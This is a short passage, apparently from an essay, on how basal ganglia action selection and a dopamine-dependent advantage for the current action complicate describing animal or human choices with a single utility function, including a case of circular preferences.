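Even when the bids share a utility function, the switch can stop the animal from acting on it. Because the current winner has an advantage, the same bids for eating and drinking can lead an animal to continue whichever it was already doing. A utility function with a fixed penalty for switching could explain this. But in the model the advantage varies with the level of dopamine, so the utility function would have to depend on dopamine too, even though none of the bidders assigns value to the dopamine level itself.

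Bids can also be inconsistent from one set of options to the next. The person who chose between flats by rent and then by size had circular preferences, yet she could have carried out each choice without hesitation, because her basal ganglia would only have had to release one movement at a time. An animal with a perfectly consistent utility function would also need to select movements this way, because it too has only one set of muscles.
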